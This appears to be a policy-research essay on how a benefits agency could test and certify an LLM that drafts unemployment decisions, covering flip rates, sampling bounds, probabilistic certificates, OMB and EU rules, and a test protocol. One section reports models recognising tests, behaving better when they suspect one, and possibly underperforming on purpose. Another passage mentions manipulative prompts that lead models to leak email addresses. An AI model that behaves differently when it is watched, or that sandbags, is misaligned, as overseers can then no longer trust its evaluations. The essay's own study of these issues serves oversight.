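Reading the system's reasons may not settle the matter for an agency, because how well written reasons predict a system's answer varies by task. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the answers of two reasoning models matched the reasoning before them. When the models had drafted secure computer code in their reasoning, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When their reasoning ended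 in a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer carried a comparable risk in only 3% to 6% of cases. Nobody has made this measurement on benefit decisions.

Cases like those in the table are a better safeguard because each one the system decides correctly eliminates a rival rule. However, they can eliminate only the rival rules that somebody thought of. Experienced referees can list the mistakes that new colleagues make, but a model may make mistakes that no colleague would.

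### Changes after the test

The fourth premise fails when a supplier alters a model without changing its name. Most of the spacecraft errors that Simpson and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.6 disappeared between March and April 2026, although the model's name, the prompt and the test software stayed the same. The model had made those errors in every repeat run, so chance cannot explain their disappearance, though it might explain the smaller changes in the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cause is unknown, but the supplier could have changed the model itself, its default settings or the software around it.

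Most of these changes were improvements, but an agency cannot count on that. A vendor can also withdraw a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds of testing, which made it impossible to repeat the tests on it.

Faults in test software can also distort scores. An earlier version of the study reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on eleven insurance scenarios. The software had cut off some responses before the model produced an answer and counted them as errors. With that fault corrected, the score was 64%.

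An agency that hosts an open model can keep the model's parameters, also called weights, unchanged for as long as it likes. An agency that uses a commercial service can require a fixed version in its contract and rerun old case files to check that the model's decisions haven't changed. Rerunning about 150 files gives a 95% chance of catching a change that affects 2% of decisions, because the chance that it affects none of those files is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Either agency also has to track its own changes, including edits to the prompt and additions to the database of past appeals.

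### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The blogger infers that future versions will always recognise tests, and suspects that the model underperformed on some biology tests because it recognised them. The suspicion is a guess based on conflicting results from outside evaluators, but recognising a test could lower a score as well as raise it.

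The best-documented example is older and involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly expressed suspicion of a test in about 13% of its exchanges with an automated auditor, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious material, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness of testing had contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

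However, in the same experiment, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models even with those signals suppressed, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that awareness worked in a fairly innocent way, with the model's principles becoming more prominent when it recognised a test. All of this evidence also comes from tests of honesty and safety, and a model has less reason to treat an unemployment file as a test, particularly if the file is real.

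Still, a vignette with eight numbered facts looks like an exam question, and a model might check exceptions more carefully there than in a rambling transcript. An agency can reduce the risk by mixing test files with live ones in the ordinary queue. It can also state in some test files that they are tests, and see whether the decisions change. If they do, the fifth premise is false. If they don't, the model may have recognised both sets as tests without showing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that observing no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

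### What accuracy implies about consistency

Suppose the first two premises hold and the agency knows the system's accuracy exactly. Let *a* be the share of correct decisions on each of two equivalent wordings, and suppose the law allows one answer in every case. Two decisions can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

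flip rate ≤ (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) = 2(1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy, the flip rate can be anything from 0 to 20%. If a model makes ten errors on 100 cases under each of two wordings, no decisions flip when the errors fall on the same ten cases, and 20 flip when they fall on entirely different cases. To guarantee a flip rate of 1% or less from accuracy alone, an agency would need a system that is right 99.5% of the time.

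The share of cases that a system can get wrong in at least one wording grows with the number of wordings tested. With *k* wordings of each case and accuracy *a*, that share can be as high as *k*(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy with ten wordings, the system could get every case wrong at least once.

By the same inequality, a flip rate of *d* proves an average error rate of at least *d*/2, as derived earlier. An agency can calculate this minimum without knowing a single correct answer. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it where correct outputs are unknown or expensive to establish, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a review of 93 studies. If two outputs break a relation that every correct program must satisfy, the program has a fault, even if nobody can tell which output is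 wrong. This saves a good deal of money in benefits work, because establishing the right answer takes a referee's time, while comparing two outputs takes almost none.

The minimum error rate holds only where the law allows one answer, and the true rate may be much higher. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave contradictory answers on 21% of logic problems, which implies an average error rate of at least 10%, but its error rate on the original problems was 26%.

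### How much 300 files can show

An agency sees a system's results on only a sample of files. If the system decides 270 of 300 randomly chosen files correctly, its score is 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 86% to 93%. A contract that requires 90% accuracy could therefore refer to either the test score or the true accuracy. If 270 correct answers are enough to pass, a system with a true accuracy of 87% will pass about one time in 14. If the supplier must show with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 90%, the system needs about 279 correct answers.

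A test that finds no flips can still miss a low flip rate. If the true rate is *d*, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent pairs is (1 − *d*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *d* is about 1%, so zero flips in 300 pairs rule out a rate much above 1%. Ruling out a rate much above 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs. At the volume of appeals that Oregon decided in November 2025, a 1% flip rate would mean that about 12 people a month would have received a different result if their case had been described in an equivalent way.

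The calculation requires 300 different cases with one pair each. Thirty pairs from each of ten cases provide much less information. If flips within a case have a correlation of 0.3, those 300 pairs provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, and finding no flips rules out only flip rates above roughly 9%.

It also covers only the kinds of wording that the agency sampled. Suppose that 5% of real claimants write through a machine translator, that the test included none of them, and that the system flips on 40% of their cases. The overall flip rate would then be at least 2%, twice the supposed limit, and a larger sample of the same kind would still miss these cases.

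### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Repeated sampling from one prompt can miss rare answers. Wadhwa and colleagues built a program that calculates the probabilities instead. It explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable, and uses a fixed check to sort each complete response into acceptable or unacceptable. At any moment,

*P*_lower = total probability of the acceptable responses found so far

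*P*_upper = 1 − total probability of the unacceptable responses found so far

The true probability of an acceptable response lies between the two bounds. Suppose that a model has to answer version A of the missed-shift case in one word, and that "denied" has a probability of 93%, "granted" 4%, and all unexplored responses together 3%. The probability of the correct decision, "denied", is then between 93% and 96%, so the file meets a threshold of 90%. If the figures were 85%, 6% and 9%, the range would be 85% to 94%, and the file would stay unresolved because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

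To generalize to many prompts, the researchers drew 300 at random from a defined collection, ran the calculation on each, and put a confidence interval around the share with a given result. Looking for harmful behavior, they tested deliberately manipulative prompts on a privacy task. They certified with 95% confidence that, for each of five open models, at least 42% of the prompts had a more than 10% chance of getting the model to reveal a leaked email address. A benefits agency would instead count the files that meet its threshold. If 285 of 300 randomly drawn files did, it could certify that at least about 92% of the files in the collection meet it.

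The method is practical for short outputs, taking about two minutes per prompt. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling program using the same amount of compute. Because the certificate applies to a particular set of weights, anyone who has them can repeat the calculation, which helps with the fourth premise.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify something narrower, namely how far random typos and changes of format can move a model's internal scores. Let the score be the lead of "denied" over "granted". If *C* is the largest average shift that the changes cause, *V* the largest variance of the shift, and *m* the number of files, then with probability at least 1 − φ no score moves by more than

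ε = *C* + √(*Vm*/φ)

A decision whose lead exceeds ε is safe from these changes. With invented values of *C* = 0.2, *V* = 0.0001, *m* = 100 and φ = 0.05, ε is about 0.65. Reducing random scatter is not enough because of the term *C*. If typos consistently push the score towards "granted", the decision may change no matter how small the variance is. The experiments used three small open models and answers that depended on a single token.

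Both kinds of certificate leave out much of what an agency needs to know. Each depends on a chosen collection of texts, so it applies to claimants only if the first two premises hold. A collection that varies only typos and format does not cover a different order of events or a different narrator. The first method also needs a fixed check of each response, which for benefit decisions means an answer key. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide in full, and it covers only sampling at temperature 1 and responses of limited length. The privacy tests stopped at 16 tokens and the coding tests at 32, far fewer than a written decision needs. A certificate for the model's weights does not cover the search program that selects the law. Neither method can distinguish a system that follows the statute from one that follows a different rule but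 gives the same results on the sample.

### Three views of what to certify

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) argue in *Towards Robust LLMs* that a mathematical proof of how a network behaves on every permitted input is out of reach for models with billions of parameters, and that a probability of failure, measured from enough samples, is a practical substitute. Aviation guidelines already call for such probabilities. On networks small enough for exact calculation, their sampling method came within one percentage point of the exact figure. They then applied it to language models that classify the mood of a sentence, creating up to 1,000 versions of each sentence by replacing words with similar ones.

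In their own results, robustness varied between models, between categories within one task and between types of change, so a good figure for one combination is weak evidence about another. Automatic word replacement is also risky in law, because programs that find similar words often rate "before" and "after" as similar, and swapping them in the missed-shift case would change a material fact. More sampling can strengthen the argument's first two premises, but not the other three.

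The opposite extreme is the view that behaviour can never establish which rule someone follows. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out the classic argument. In his example, a person has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No record of past answers can settle which of the two the person was using, and Kripke's sceptic also argues that no fact about the person's mind can.

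The argument applies equally to referees, so it is not an objection to language models in particular. Agencies appoint referees without proving which rule they follow, partly because people with similar training tend to extend a rule to new cases in similar ways. The spacecraft errors are a reason to doubt that models always extend rules as people do. Simpson and colleagues reach a related practical conclusion from a different argument. They prefer a rule engine because it moves the uncertainty into the drafting of the conditions, where experts can inspect it. A rule engine answers the sceptic on dates and deadlines, but not on good cause.

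A third approach is to certify the whole procedure, including review and appeal, instead of asking whether the model alone applies the law. A procedure can be sound even if one part makes mistakes, provided another part catches them. OMB takes roughly this approach by requiring federal agencies to combine testing with monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. Courts already judge agencies in a similar way, by asking whether the final decision has adequate reasons and whether the claimant had a fair hearing.

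However, the other parts of the system may not catch these errors. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argued in "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) that hearings and appeals could not by themselves make welfare decisions accurate, and that agencies also needed systematic quality control. For example, if a system wrongly denies 500 people, a fifth of them appeal, and 80% of those win, appeals correct only 80 of the 500 decisions. Appeals are even less likely to expose an inconsistency, because each claimant sees only one decision.

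Certifying the procedure is the most defensible of the three aims because it does not require proving the third premise. But an agency that chooses this aim has to test the reviewers as well as the model, and it still needs a sample large enough to show how often wrong or inconsistent drafts reach the reviewers.

### What current rules require

OMB's Memorandum M-25-21 is the main federal policy on how US agencies use AI. It dates from 3 April 2025, according to the AI policy database AGORA (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). It succeeded a Biden administration memorandum, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academics.

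The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Under the memorandum, AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact, and a high-impact system remains so even with human oversight. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless they have a waiver.

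Those practices include testing before deployment, and the tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model may test it by sending queries and observing the outputs. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review a written impact assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor for changes to the system or its context, which directly addresses the fourth premise. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

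The memorandum sets no pass mark and doesn't require tests with reworded files, so an agency could comply without measuring a flip rate. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The definition of AI excludes systems that only follow human-written rules, so it doesn't cover a rule engine without a language model. The policy covers federal agencies, so it doesn't directly govern the state employees who decide unemployment appeals.

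In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Systems should also be resilient to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. This comes closer than the American memorandum to requiring consistency across wordings, but neither specifies what level is acceptable. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

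These obligations are not yet in force. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The legislature cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It chose a fixed date, so the obligations will apply even if the standards are late.

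### A test protocol for a benefits agency

An agency that wanted to test each premise could proceed as follows. The numbers suit a state with a few thousand appeals a year.

1. Record the version of the model, its settings, the prompt, the legal database and the surrounding software, and freeze them all for the test.
2. Publish the pass marks and the list of material facts for each type of case before the first run.
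3. Draw 600 closed appeals at random from the past year and keep them from the vendor. Prepare a separate set on rare provisions and report its results separately.
4. Have a second referee decide each appeal from the record, without seeing the original decision or the model's draft. At Nevada's average of three hours, this takes 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. A third referee resolves any disagreement about a rule. If the disagreement concerns a standard and both decisions are defensible, accept either as correct but still count a flip.
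5. Produce an equivalent second version of every file. Claimants' advocates write some, employers' representatives write others and a language model writes the rest. For long transcripts, reword only the testimony on disputed issues. Someone else checks each version against the list of material facts.
6. For 200 of the appeals, write a further version in which one material fact changes or disappears, so that a different decision is due. Include cases that expose plausible wrong rules.
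7. Send every version through the ordinary queue among live files, without issuing the results. Count the first output as the decision, since a claimant gets only one, then run each text five more times to estimate how much variation comes from chance. Run the original files once more with a notice that they are tests.
8. Give referees who have not seen these appeals a sample of the drafts, including wrong ones, and compare what they sign with the agreed decisions.
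9. After launch, rerun 150 fixed files every week and after every known change. Compare any differences with the chance variation found in step 7, and suspend the system if they exceed it. Repeat the full test each year with new appeals.
10. Tell claimants that a model drafted the decision and which facts it relied on, and give any appeal to someone who has not seen the draft.

The pass marks below are examples. The last column states what a pass would rule out with 95% confidence.

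| Measure | Sample | Pass mark | A pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on the original file | 600 files | 580 correct | Accuracy below 95% |
| Same decision on the equivalent version | 600 pairs | At most 6 flips | A flip rate above 2% |
| Correct new decision after a material change | 200 files | 190 correct | A success rate below 91% |

At the flip rates that Priest measured on consumer complaints, 600 pairs would produce about 16 to 38 flips, so none of those systems would be likely to meet these marks. An agency could choose looser marks, but it should do so before it sees the results.

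If a system passes, the agency can issue a finding that stays within the evidence:

> On appeals like those of the past year, in the kinds of wording we tested, this version of the system decided correctly at least 95% of the time and changed its decision between equivalent descriptions at most 2% of the time. We have 95% confidence in each figure. This finding expires after twelve months, or earlier if the system or the statute changes.
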